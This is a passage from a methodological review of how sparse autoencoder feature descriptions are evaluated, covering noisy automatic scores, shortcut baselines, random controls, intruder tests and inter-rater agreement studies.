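Papers on SAEs often use these scores to argue that one kind of SAE is better than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared three kinds and estimated how much each factor contributes to the variance in scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, their main text gives 59 percent for the random draw and less than 7 percent for the kind of SAE, while their detailed breakdown gives 50 and 2 percent. The kind of SAE mattered most for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15 percent of the variance and the corpus for 46 percent.

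Much of the draw's effect on simulation scores seems to be a shift that all features share. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score in the five draws was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If the draw affected each feature independently, the effects would largely cancel over some 240 features, and the average would move by only about 0.02. The averages on Apertus-8B followed the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something common to all features in a draw must be responsible, perhaps the way the test passages were arranged. Someone who scored one SAE on the third draw and another on the fifth would therefore get very different scores even if the two SAEs were equally good.

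In other cases, the ranking of features changes even though the averages are stable. Average detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw and the ten highest in another had, on average, fewer than one feature in common. Two lists of ten picked at random from the 239 features would share 0.4 on average. After rewording, about nine of the top ten features stayed in the top ten. The coarseness of the score probably contributes to the instability across draws. Each detection score is based on yes/no answers for ten active and ten inactive passages, so it moves in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation across features is also about 0.05, so many features are tied.

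Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer and one layer of each model, and they describe their variance estimates as approximate. The kind of SAE may also account for only a small share of the variance because the three kinds are about equally interpretable, in which case even a perfect scoring method would show little difference between them.

Noisy scores matter less for HypotheSAEs, because it scores each description on ten times as many texts as the detection test here. Noise might still make it keep the second-best description, but cannot make a useless description predict clicks in the final test on held-out texts.

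### How precise an average is

Averages over many features can be precise even when individual scores are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs. One of these tests has a language model describe 1,000 randomly chosen features and scores the descriptions by detection. Chanin ran it five times with different seeds on one of Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across runs. If a single feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 features has a standard deviation of 0.1/√1000, or about 0.003.

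Chanin also calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is reliable at the 95 percent level:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

Here s is the standard deviation between runs. The factor √2 allows for noise in both scores, and 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five runs. For the description test, the result is 0.016.

A smaller sample of features raises this threshold. In *C²R* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues present a training method that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several features. They scored 128 features per SAE and found no significant effect of the method on interpretability. If the noise comes mainly from which features are sampled, the smallest reliable difference with 128 features would be about 0.045. Their result therefore rules out a large loss of interpretability, but not a small one.

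Whether a score is precise enough also depends on how much the SAEs differ. Chanin trained four SAEs of deliberately different designs and scored each repeatedly during training. On the description test, the differences between the four were only 1.8 times as large as the fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next. For reconstruction error, the ratio was 14.2. Chanin concludes that picking the best of these SAEs from a single checkpoint would be roughly a coin flip. For four SAEs with more similar designs, the test could not separate differences in design from differences between training runs.

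Chanin checked some of the other tests in SAEBench by training SAEs on artificial data with known features. Two tests proved unreliable. One measures whether switching off a few features removes an unwanted association from a classifier, and a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on it. Chanin could not check the description test this way, because artificial features have no meaning in ordinary language. The audit therefore shows that the description test's average score changes little when the test is rerun on one SAE, but not whether people would find an SAE with a higher average easier to interpret.

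### Scoring without reading the description

A score can come out the same every time and still measure the wrong thing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a simple rule would do using only clues left by the way the test was built, without the description or the text.

The clearest case is the fuzzing test on Neuronpedia. In a typical run, the scorer checks the marked tokens in 20 passages that activate the feature and in five that do not, where the marks are on arbitrary tokens. The two groups carry different numbers of marks:

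1. In an active passage, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest in that passage.
2. To decide how many tokens to mark in the inactive passages, it counts all the active tokens in the active passages, however weak, and takes the average, rounded up.

Suppose every active passage has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens and zero on the rest. Only the first token reaches the 30 percent threshold, so each active passage gets one mark. The second step counts all three active tokens, so each inactive passage gets three marks. One could then classify every passage correctly by answering "no" whenever it has three marks. In the real data, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

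Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them and applied this rule to 1,001 stored runs on 500 features of GPT-2. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. However, Chen gave the rule an advantage by supplying the number of marks on the inactive passages. In a preregistered test on 500 further features, a version that used only the marks reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a much smaller set of runs for Gemma 2, the comparison without that advantage was inconclusive.

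Simulation tests contain similar clues. Neuronpedia cuts most of its passages so that the token with the highest activation is in the middle. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. The files OpenAI released in 2023 list the five passages with the strongest activations first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else scores 0.23, while GPT-4 scored 0.16 with the descriptions. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it can't have used it as a clue.

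A rule can outscore the language models even if they don't use the same clue. To test whether they did, Chen gave the inactive passages the same pattern of marks as the active ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance level. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models behind the stored runs, had not been counting marks, since its score changed by only 0.001. The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied partly on position. It accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked, compared with a drop of under 4 points for Llama.

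These results cast more doubt on the absolute values of scores than on comparisons between them. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description when counting marks gives 0.97. But Chen did not find that the clues change which features score highest. For 49 features, simulation scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with scores on passages cut at random positions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the planned test for a harmful effect on the ranking also failed, in all 200 trials, to detect a clue that Chen had planted.

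Chen proposes a standard that any study could apply. A score counts as evidence for a description only if it beats the best rule of this kind on the same passages, and stops beating it when the scorer is given another feature's description. On the passages cut at random positions, one commercial scorer reached a correlation of 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with swapped ones, while the rules based on position scored close to zero. The scorer in HypotheSAEs judges whole texts without marks, so it has no marks to count. Swapping the descriptions would still be an easy precaution, in case the texts with high and low activations differ in some other obvious way, such as length.

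### Random networks and random features

Another way to test a score is to apply it to SAEs that should have no meaningful features. Heap and colleagues reported in 2026 that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, score close to SAEs trained on a normal language model. Anton Korznikov and colleagues found in the same year that SAEs with random feature directions also score close to fully trained ones.

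A likely reason is that even an untrained network responds to the same word in a similar way each time. An SAE can then learn a feature that is active on "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" will get a high score because it correctly predicts the feature's activations, even though the network has learned nothing about stopping.

Random controls do not always score so well. Chanin replaced the weights of a trained SAE with random ones, adjusted to keep about the same number of features active at a time. The average on SAEBench's description test fell from 0.790 to 0.694, far more than it varied between runs. The trained SAE was clearly better, but the random one still reached most of its score. Without such a control, readers cannot tell how much of an average of 0.79 comes from training.

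Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of the trained SAE, so each feature was active on the same texts as before but pointed in the wrong direction. The score on the description test was again 0.790, because that test depends only on when a feature is active. The score dropped from 0.697 to 0.290 on a test of whether features can be used to change one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

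These controls show that a high score does not by itself reveal anything about the network. An engineer who assumed it did could mistake a property of the input text for something the model had learned, or try to steer the model with a feature that cannot steer it. But a description that predicts clicks on held-out tests is just as useful to an editor if the feature came from an untrained network.

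### How papers compare their scorers with people

Many papers that use a language model as a scorer or judge include a small check against people. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to predict which texts would activate a feature. Its judgments matched those of human annotators 97.3 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. They also repeated the scoring with the larger GPT-5, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE. The two models, both from OpenAI, agreed with each other more closely than GPT-5-mini agreed with people, so replacing the human check with a second model would have overstated the reliability of the scores.

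Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who described features by their effects on a model's output, used an "alternative annotator test" with three graduate students and 100 examples. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as that person did. This is a sensible way to decide whether a model can replace one annotator, but if the annotators often disagree among themselves, a model can pass without being very accurate.

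The third check requires a harder judgment. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) presents an AI agent that describes which inputs activate a feature, which words the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature activates on text about tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro rates the stated connection from 1 to 5, and 4 or more is a pass.

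Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 of these features without seeing the model's ratings or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's, and they agreed with its pass or fail decision on 38 and 37 of the 40 features. Agreement on 38 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 84 to 99 percent. A second language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rated a larger set of features on the same evidence, and its pass or fail decisions matched the first model's for only 80.4 percent of them. The researchers also checked only the rating of the connection, not the separate scores for inputs and outputs.

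Graduate students and SAE specialists are not typical readers. A specialist who has looked at hundreds of features knows what pattern a description such as "formal or technical writing" usually refers to. An editor or a survey researcher might apply the same description to different texts, and two editors might disagree with each other.

### Why a high match rate is not enough

A match rate of 97.3 percent is compatible with a correlation of 0.74 because the two measure different things. The match rate is the share of individual judgments on which the scorer and the people agree. The correlation across features measures how closely they agree about which features have better descriptions, and it can be low even when nearly all the individual judgments match.

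An automatic scorer can agree with a person on almost every judgment and still correlate weakly with them when the features are similar in quality. Suppose both use the descriptions of ten features to judge 15 texts per feature. By the person's judgments, five descriptions are right on all 15 texts and the other five on 14. The scorer disagrees with the person about one text for each of four features, which lowers two of the perfect descriptions to 14 and raises two of the others to 15. The scorer and the person agree on 146 of 150 judgments, or 97.3 percent, but the correlation between their scores for the ten features is only 0.2. If the person's scores had ranged evenly from 6 to 15, four disagreements of the same size could have left the correlation at 0.98.

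Easy texts inflate the match rate further, and most random inactive passages are easy. If 95 of 100 test texts have nothing to do with the description, the scorer and the person will both mark all 95 as non-matches. They can then disagree on three of the five harder texts and still match on 97 percent overall.

### What a stronger check would need

The most informative texts for such a check are near misses, which resemble the description but do not activate the feature. For "asks the reader a question", these would include headlines that quote someone else's question. The features should range from well described to badly described, because a scorer that cannot recognise a bad description is little help in choosing between candidate descriptions.

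The check should also cover several random draws, because poor repeatability limits how well a score can agree with anything else. A standard formula relates the correlation a study observes to the one it would observe with error-free measurements:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the people)

Detection scores on Pythia-160M had an ICC of 0.18 across draws. Even if the score measured exactly what people mean by a good description, and the people were perfectly consistent, one detection score and their verdict on the feature would correlate at only √0.18, or 0.42, when the two came from different draws. When a scorer and people judge the same texts, the choice of texts affects both, so comparing them does not capture this source of error. Averaging over several draws reduces the error. The reliability of an average of m draws is m × ICC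 / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC), so at an ICC of 0.18 it takes 14 draws to reach 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues ask authors to report at least the number of draws, the corpus, how they sampled passages, the explainer and one measure of stability.

The people who check the scorer should resemble those who will use the descriptions, and several of them should judge each text independently. The scorer's agreement with them can then be compared with their agreement with each other, corrected for chance. If two editors agree on 85 percent of the difficult texts and the scorer agrees with them on 84 percent, the scorer does about as well as another editor would.

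## Tests in which people recognise or apply a feature

In a recognition test, people see several texts on which a feature is active and one on which it is not, and try to pick out the odd one without a description of the feature. This shows whether the feature has a pattern that people can see. In an application test, people read a description of the feature and mark the texts that fit it, which shows whether different people understand the description in the same way.

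### Word intrusion

The best-known recognition test is word intrusion, which Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Reading Tea Leaves* to check whether the topics found by topic models make sense to people. Participants see the five most probable words of one topic mixed in random order with a sixth word, the intruder, which they try to identify. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple" at once. In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", the words have nothing in common, so people guess and are right about one time in six. The intruder must be improbable in the tested topic but probable in some other topic, because people might otherwise pick it just because it is a rare word.

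A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of participants who find the intruder. Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. Eight workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, answered each question. One topic's top words were "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words.

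Until then, researchers had mostly compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to the words of texts it has not seen. Chang and colleagues found that a better likelihood did not mean more readable topics, and that across all the models precision tended to fall as likelihood rose. The correlated topic model, which learns which topics tend to occur together, usually had the best likelihood of the three, but people were worst at finding its intruders. The test itself may partly explain this, because an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot.

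A companion test, topic intrusion, checks how a model assigns topics to whole texts. Participants saw an article's title and first few sentences, along with four topics. Three were the topics to which the model gave the largest shares of the article, and the fourth was an intruder with a small share. A correct answer scores 0. If the intruder's share is 0.01 and a participant picks a topic with a share of 0.20, the answer scores log(0.01/0.20) = −3.0. People did well on the Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and badly on the one called "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. The correlated topic model generally did worst on this test too.

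Success at word intrusion also depends on what the participants know. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) used the test on one classical and two neural topic models. One topic from the *New York Times* included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", and another included "mourns", "heartfelt" and "board of directors". Both make sense to someone who knows that the newspaper prints property listings and death notices, but only 23 percent of workers found the intruder in each. Workers said they knew most of the words in over 90 percent of cases for two of the models, but only 70 percent for the third. When the researchers dropped answers from people who did not know the words, the third model's score rose substantially.

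Hoyle and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 3, how well the words of each topic go together. The classical model did better on these ratings, but one of the neural models did better on word intrusion. The death-notice topic averaged 2.6, even though few people could find its intruder. Researchers who run only one of these tests could therefore pick different models depending on which test they use.

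Neither test detects duplicate features, so three features about rude restaurant staff could each pass word intrusion. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) proposes a task called topic word mixing to measure whether people see two topics as distinct.

### Intruders among word vectors

Word intrusion works for any feature that assigns a value to each word. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) applied it to word vectors, the lists of numbers a neural model uses to represent single words. They trained a sparse autoencoder to turn each word's 300 numbers into 1,000 mostly inactive features. For each of 300 randomly chosen features, they showed three workers the four words that activated it most and one intruder.

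The workers' majority answer was right for 68 percent of features derived from GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, and 75 percent of those derived from word2vec, another set. For the original vectors, it was right only 23 and 26 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 20 percent for guessing. An earlier method for making word vectors sparse scored 28 and 42 percent, so sparsity alone was not enough to make the features readable.

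For the original GloVe vectors, all three workers picked the same word on 22 percent of questions, compared with 4 percent expected if they had guessed independently. Since their majority answers were barely better than chance, workers must often have agreed on a wrong word, as they did with "taxis". Agreement between people shows that they see the same pattern, which may not be the one that activates the feature.

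*Word Equations* (2020) connects recognition tests with tests of descriptions. Its word vectors have named dimensions, and participants did the intruder task with and without the dimension's name as a hint. The hint improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.040). Participants given the name can check each word against it instead of working out what the other words share.

### An intruder test for SAE features

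Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to SAE features by replacing words with passages. They consider a feature interpretable if people can intuitively tell which texts activate it, even if nobody can express its meaning in a short sentence. They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and built each question in four steps:

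1. Rank the passages that activate the feature by activation, divide them into ten equal groups and pick one group at random.
2. Draw four passages of 32 tokens from that group and mark the tokens on which the feature is active.
3. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one.
4. Mark random tokens in the intruder, matching the average number of marks in the other four passages, rounded down.

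People found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average over 56 features, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They averaged 78 percent on questions that used the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80 percent for a third of the features and below 30 percent for one in seven. But the participants were Paulo and Belrose themselves, specialists who knew how the test worked. Editors or survey researchers might do worse.

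Five language models also took the test. The correlation between a model's scores for the 56 features and the human scores ranged from 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, which found only 27 percent of intruders, to 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude mostly scored lower than people did, which suggests that it was not relying on patterns too subtle for people to notice. On a set of 40 features, the correlation between two people's scores was 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

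These correlations are encouraging because people and models did the same task, and every question had a known answer. But the estimates are rough. With 40 features, an observed correlation of 0.87 is compatible with a true value of about 0.77 to 0.93. Each person answered only three to five questions per feature on this set. With four questions, a feature could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent.

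The marks may also give away some answers, because some features are active on several adjacent tokens, while the marks in an intruder fall at random. A participant could sometimes pick the passage with scattered marks without reading it, much as Chen's rule beat the fuzzing test by counting marks.

Paulo and Belrose also used the test to see whether a feature's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. All five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different strength group. If features were only present or absent, accuracy would stay near 20 percent. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51 percent when four passages came from the strongest group and the intruder came from the weakest. Accuracy fell to about 13 percent with four weak passages and a strong intruder. Strong activations therefore seem to share a clearer pattern than weak ones.

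### Passing the test on a simpler pattern

A participant can find the intruder by noticing a simpler pattern than the one the researcher cares about. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) demonstrated this with features from a model that predicts protein shapes. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so it resembles a text written in a 20-letter alphabet. The study replaced human participants with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and showed it one intruder and four stretches of protein that activated a feature.

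Across 5,640 questions about 141 features, the language model found 34.3 percent of the intruders. A rule that used only the identities of the marked amino acids found 36.3 percent. The language model reached at least 50 percent accuracy on 17 features, and the rule did so on 16 of those 17. Most of these 17 features may therefore have reached that level because they respond mostly to one amino acid, whatever its role in the protein.

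This pattern is real but easy to recognise. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders with the same amino acids marked, so that participants have to use the context. For the feature "asks the reader a question", the equivalent intruder would also contain a question mark.

### Applying a written definition

Wang and colleagues tested whether people apply the definitions of LFD's features more consistently than those of TBM's concepts. They chose the task of predicting sarcasm, on which TBM had done much better, and the task of recognising science and technology news, on which LFD had done slightly better. This let them check whether any advantage in clarity appeared only where LFD also predicted better.

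Wang and colleagues recruited 194 raters through Prolific, an online panel for research studies. Raters had to be fluent in English and have an approval rate of at least 95 percent from earlier studies. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or spent less than five minutes on the survey, which left at least three raters per feature. Everyone rating a given feature applied its definition to the same 25 texts. The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters, then averaged over pairs and features. They also compared the raters' majority answer with the answers of the language model that had applied the features during training. The figures after ± show the spread.

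| Task | Who is compared | LFD | TBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Pairs of people | 0.69 ± 0.26 | 0.27 ± 0.23 |
| Sarcasm | Majority of people and the model | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.12 |
| Science and technology news | Pairs of people | 0.68 ± 0.28 | 0.45 ± 0.19 |
| Science and technology news | Majority of people and the model | 0.84 ± 0.26 | 0.43 ± 0.36 |

People agreed with each other more about LFD's features than about TBM's concepts, and the difference was significant at the 5 percent level on both tasks. Average agreement for LFD was close to the 0.70 that the method requires between its two language models. Agreement on TBM's concepts was well below that, even on sarcasm, where they predicted better.

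Occasional mistakes can explain why people agreed with the model at 0.99 but with each other at only 0.69. Suppose half of the texts have a feature and each of three people independently marks 8.5 percent of the texts wrongly. Any two of them then have a kappa of (1 − 2 × 0.085)² = 0.69. The majority is wrong only when at least two people mark the same text wrongly, which happens about 2 percent of the time, so the majority's kappa with error-free marks is 0.96. LFD's sarcasm features roughly fit this pattern, which suggests that people understood the definitions in the same way and sometimes made mistakes.

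For TBM's sarcasm concepts, taking the majority of people's answers did not bring them closer to the model's. Two language models also disagreed about these concepts, with an average kappa of 0.18. Wang and colleagues point out that a classifier can predict well from such concepts even though a person who reads the definitions will not reproduce the marks behind its predictions. For example, a loan applicant contesting a decision based on such a concept would be arguing about a property that the lender's model had measured differently.

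### Ratings of label leakage

A further 38 Prolific raters judged whether each feature merely restated the target variable. They covered all ten tasks on which Wang and colleagues had compared the methods, with at least three raters per task after the same exclusions. The scale ran from 1, for a feature that nearly gives the answer, to 5, for one independent of it. Two worked examples in the introduction showed raters how to use the scale.

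LFD's average rating was higher on all ten tasks. The gap was largest for world news (2.17 points) and sarcasm (1.93 points). Four of TBM's six sarcasm concepts received the lowest possible rating: "mock sincerity", "subtle irony", "exaggerated emotional tone" and "emotional inconsistency". The human ratings revealed a fault that the automatic correlation test had not detected.

Each task had only a few raters, so the consistency across tasks is more convincing than the size of any one gap. The ratings also favour narrow features, because a search pattern for one particular phrase will seem independent of the answer almost regardless of whether it teaches an analyst anything.

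### Where LFD's agreement comes from

LFD's features include both regular expressions and reading instructions, and people agree on the two kinds to very different degrees. A computer applies a regular expression the same way every time, so its kappa is 1. Human raters work from a definition in words and can make mistakes, but deciding whether an article contains a final score, for example, takes little interpretation. Across all ten tasks, LFD's features had an average kappa of 0.97 between two language models, compared with about 0.20 for TBM's concepts. Much of LFD's high agreement presumably comes from the regular expressions.

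For the news task, Wang and colleagues separately report the five features with reading instructions that had enough human ratings:

| Features on the news task | Agreement between models | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| LFD, five features with reading instructions | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| TBM, nine concepts | 0.42 | 0.45 |

People agreed no better on these five LFD features than on TBM's concepts. Agreement averaged 0.68 across all of LFD's rated news features, so the others must have averaged more than 0.68. LFD's advantage in human agreement on this task therefore came from its simpler features.

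The five features had also passed LFD's screen for agreement between models. If raters make mistakes independently and half of the texts have the feature, the models' kappa of 0.75 means that each model marks about 7 percent of texts wrongly, while the people's kappa of 0.39 means that each person marks about 19 percent wrongly. The models probably share habits of interpretation that the written instructions do not convey to people. Wang and colleagues therefore treat agreement between models as an upper bound on agreement between people for this kind of feature.

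LFD's feature sets are clearer than TBM's as a whole. An auditor could apply most of an LFD classifier's features more reliably than most of TBM's. But the news results do not show that LFD's screen makes a definition clearer to people when applying it requires judgment, or that LFD's reading instructions are worse than TBM's concepts. With a spread of 0.28 between features, an average over five has a standard error of about 0.13, which is too large to distinguish 0.39 from 0.45. A larger study that reported the two kinds of feature separately would help to settle the question.

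### Why rare features have low kappas

The rarity of a feature also affects its kappa. Suppose two raters apply a description to 25 headlines. Both say yes to 1 headline and no to 20, and they disagree on the other 4, with each saying yes to 2 of them. They agree on 21 of 25, so raw agreement is 0.84. Each rater says yes to 3 of 25 headlines, or 12 percent, so chance agreement and kappa are

pₑ = 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.789

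κ = (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.24

These raters had higher raw agreement than the two coders whose raw agreement was 0.80, but their kappa was less than half the coders' 0.59. Nearly all of the raters' agreement was on headlines without the feature. Of the five headlines that at least one rater marked, they agreed on only one.

More generally, suppose each rater independently gives a wrong answer on a share η of the texts, equally often in either direction. If q is the share of texts to which each rater says yes, mistakes included, then

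κ = 1 − η(1 − η) / (q(1 − q))

The table shows this formula's results for raters who are wrong 5 or 13 percent of the time.

| Share of texts with the feature | Kappa at 5 percent errors | Kappa at 13 percent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 20 percent | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 10 percent | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 4 percent | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 1 percent | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Equally careful raters can get very different kappas depending on how common the feature is. Comparing two methods by average kappa is fair only if their features are about equally common in the texts. If LFD's five reading-based features were rarer than TBM's concepts, their rarity could explain part of the raters' low agreement on them.

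A small sample makes the problem worse. If a feature is present in 4 percent of texts, a random sample of 25 texts has a 36 percent chance of containing none with the feature. If both raters then correctly answer no for every text, kappa is undefined, because observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing the sample so that about half of the texts activate the feature. The result then measures how well people apply the definition to that mixture, and it can be much better than their performance on the full collection. Suppose 10 of 1,000 headlines have a feature and a rater is wrong 5 percent of the time. The rater will mark 9 or 10 of the headlines that have the feature and about 50 that don't, so only about 16 percent of the marked headlines will have it.

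Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the table's 13 percent error rate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether images matched descriptions of neurons in an image model. The concepts were unambiguous, such as "lizard", so error rates for subtle properties of texts could be higher.

To reduce the effect of such errors, Oikarinen and colleagues combine the answers of several raters using Bayes' rule. Suppose a concept is present in 1 percent of images and three raters all say yes. The probability of three yes answers is 0.87³ = 0.659 if the concept is present and 0.13³ = 0.0022 if it is absent, so

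P(present) = (0.01 × 0.659) / (0.01 × 0.659 + 0.99 × 0.0022) = 0.75

If only two of the three raters say yes, the probability that the image is a match falls to 0.06, but a majority vote would still count it as one. Like the error limits based on kappa, this calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently.

### Choosing raters, texts and controls

With more raters and texts, a study can detect smaller differences. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that, under their assumptions, a comparison of topic models needs at least 15 workers per topic for a 90 percent chance of finding a real difference. The original word intrusion study had only eight. Cost is one reason panels are small, and *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* names it as one of the main obstacles to the test.

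With 25 texts, the kappa of a single pair of raters is imprecise. If half the texts have the feature and the observed kappa is 0.69, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to almost 1. Using three raters gives three pairs, but this reduces the error only somewhat because the pairs share raters and texts. Wang and colleagues could compare methods because they averaged over many features, but their design gives much weaker evidence about any one definition.

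Attention checks and time limits remove people who click at random, but they do not show whether the rest understood the task. Questions with known answers are better for that. Hoyle and colleagues mixed 16 deliberately meaningless topics into their rating task, and workers correctly gave them low ratings. Language models need such controls too. When Jedryszek and Crook limited their model's answers to 16 tokens, it found only 17 percent of intruders for features that each stood for one amino acid. With 512 tokens, it found 97 percent. Because these features were easy to interpret, the low score pointed to a fault in the test rather than in the features.

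A study also needs a comparison condition, because a score such as 65 percent is hard to interpret alone. Subramanian and colleagues used the original word vectors as a baseline, and Wang and colleagues used TBM's concepts. Paulo and Belrose compared people with language models but did not have people judge another set of features, such as those of an untrained network. Their result shows that people can recognise many SAE features, but it does not show how much of this is due to the SAE's training.

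### When recognition and description come apart

A feature can be easy to recognise and still have a poor description. Paulo and Belrose compared human accuracy on the intruder test with two automatic scores of the descriptions of 56 features. Human accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing score but only 0.50 with the detection score. Noise in the scores accounts for some of the mismatch, but a description can also miss a pattern that people see in the examples.

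Jedryszek and Crook checked descriptions against a database of known protein properties. A description such as "active on amino acids that bind zinc" makes one claim about the kind of amino acid and another about its context, in this case binding zinc. For the 17 features that passed the intruder test, all the claims about amino acids held, unsurprisingly, because the language model that wrote the descriptions had seen the marked amino acids. The claims about context held in only 11 of the 16 cases that the researchers could test. Another feature failed the intruder test because only 42 percent of its intruders were found, but the database confirmed that it was active mainly where zinc binds.

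An application test has a different limitation, because people can agree on how to apply a description that misstates an SAE feature. Researchers therefore also have to compare people's marks with the feature's activations.

Many studies make that comparison only for the inputs with the highest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about retrievers, but its description is "mentions dogs". Every text that strongly activates it mentions a dog, so raters would judge the description a perfect match. They would never see the texts about poodles on which the feature is inactive.

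Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation between human marks and activations over the whole collection. Having three people mark every image would cost about $600 per description, so they mainly show raters images that activate the neuron strongly and that a cheaper model rates as likely to match the description. They then give those images less weight to correct for oversampling them. An image that was 20 times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw counts one twentieth as much. Together with the Bayesian method, this sampling cut the estimated cost of their full study from $108,000 to $720. The same approach should work for texts, with a language model first estimating which texts match the description.

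Intruder tests can also miss texts on which a feature is wrongly inactive. Tian and colleagues tested this with people, using only features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test. Each question showed several passages that activate a feature and one new passage, and people rated how similar the new one was. The new passage was one of three kinds, and the raters did not know which:

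| New passage | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A real passage that activates the feature | 24 | 83 percent "indistinguishable" |
| A generated passage that should activate the feature but does not | 62 | 79 percent "indistinguishable" |
| A passage generated for an unrelated feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

An intruder test cannot reveal such failures, because every passage it presents as an example of the feature is one that activates it.

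## Tests of whether features help people

People may recognise a feature and apply its description consistently but still get no use from it. For example, an editor could correctly mark every headline that "asks the reader a question" and still not write better headlines. People's own reports that a feature helps them are the weakest evidence that it does. Evidence is stronger when the feature matches the reasons people gave for a choice without having seen the feature. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which people do a task better with the feature than without it.

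### Asking people whether a feature is helpful

Several studies take their rating questions from LLooM, a tool in which a language model proposes concepts for a collection of texts and defines each with a yes/no question. *Concept Induction* (Lam et al., 2024) tested LLooM with two researchers on texts they had already published work about. One had studied hostility between political parties in social media posts, and the other had studied abstracts from a conference on user interfaces. In a one-hour session, each explored the texts with LLooM and with BERTopic, and marked the results as helpful, uninterpretable or overlapping.

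The first researcher found 18 of LLooM's 20 concepts helpful, compared with 5 of BERTopic's 8 topics. The second found all 16 of LLooM's concepts helpful, compared with 8 of BERTopic's 12 topics. Both rejected some of BERTopic's topics, so they were not approving everything they saw. But BERTopic presents a topic as a list of words, such as "oil, gas, energy, strategic", so LLooM's higher ratings may partly be due to its readable sentences. One of the researchers also worried that ready-made categories might affect their judgment of the data.

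Movva and colleagues used two of these criteria to check the features that WIMHF finds in preference data. They recruited three machine-learning researchers from outside the project, who answered yes or no to two questions about each feature:

- **Helpful.** Does the description help you understand what people prefer, and would you explore it further?
- **Interpretable.** Is the meaning clear, and could you easily decide whether an answer has the property?

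All 47 features were interpretable to at least two of the three raters, and 41 were helpful to at least two. Movva and colleagues call this a "sniff test", which is a fair description because the raters saw only the strongest candidates. These were the ten most predictive features from each of five datasets, minus three that were not significant when tested alongside the others. The raters saw no features from another method and no deliberately bad ones, so it is unknown how many of those they would have rejected. It is also unknown whether a language model could have gotten similar ratings by inventing plausible preferences without looking at the data.

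Counting majorities also hides disagreement. If each of three raters independently says yes to 78 percent of features, a majority will approve 88 percent of them (0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22), which is about the share rated helpful here. The interpretability question has another weakness because it asks raters to predict whether they could apply a description. Wang and colleagues measured this directly by having several people apply descriptions to the same texts.

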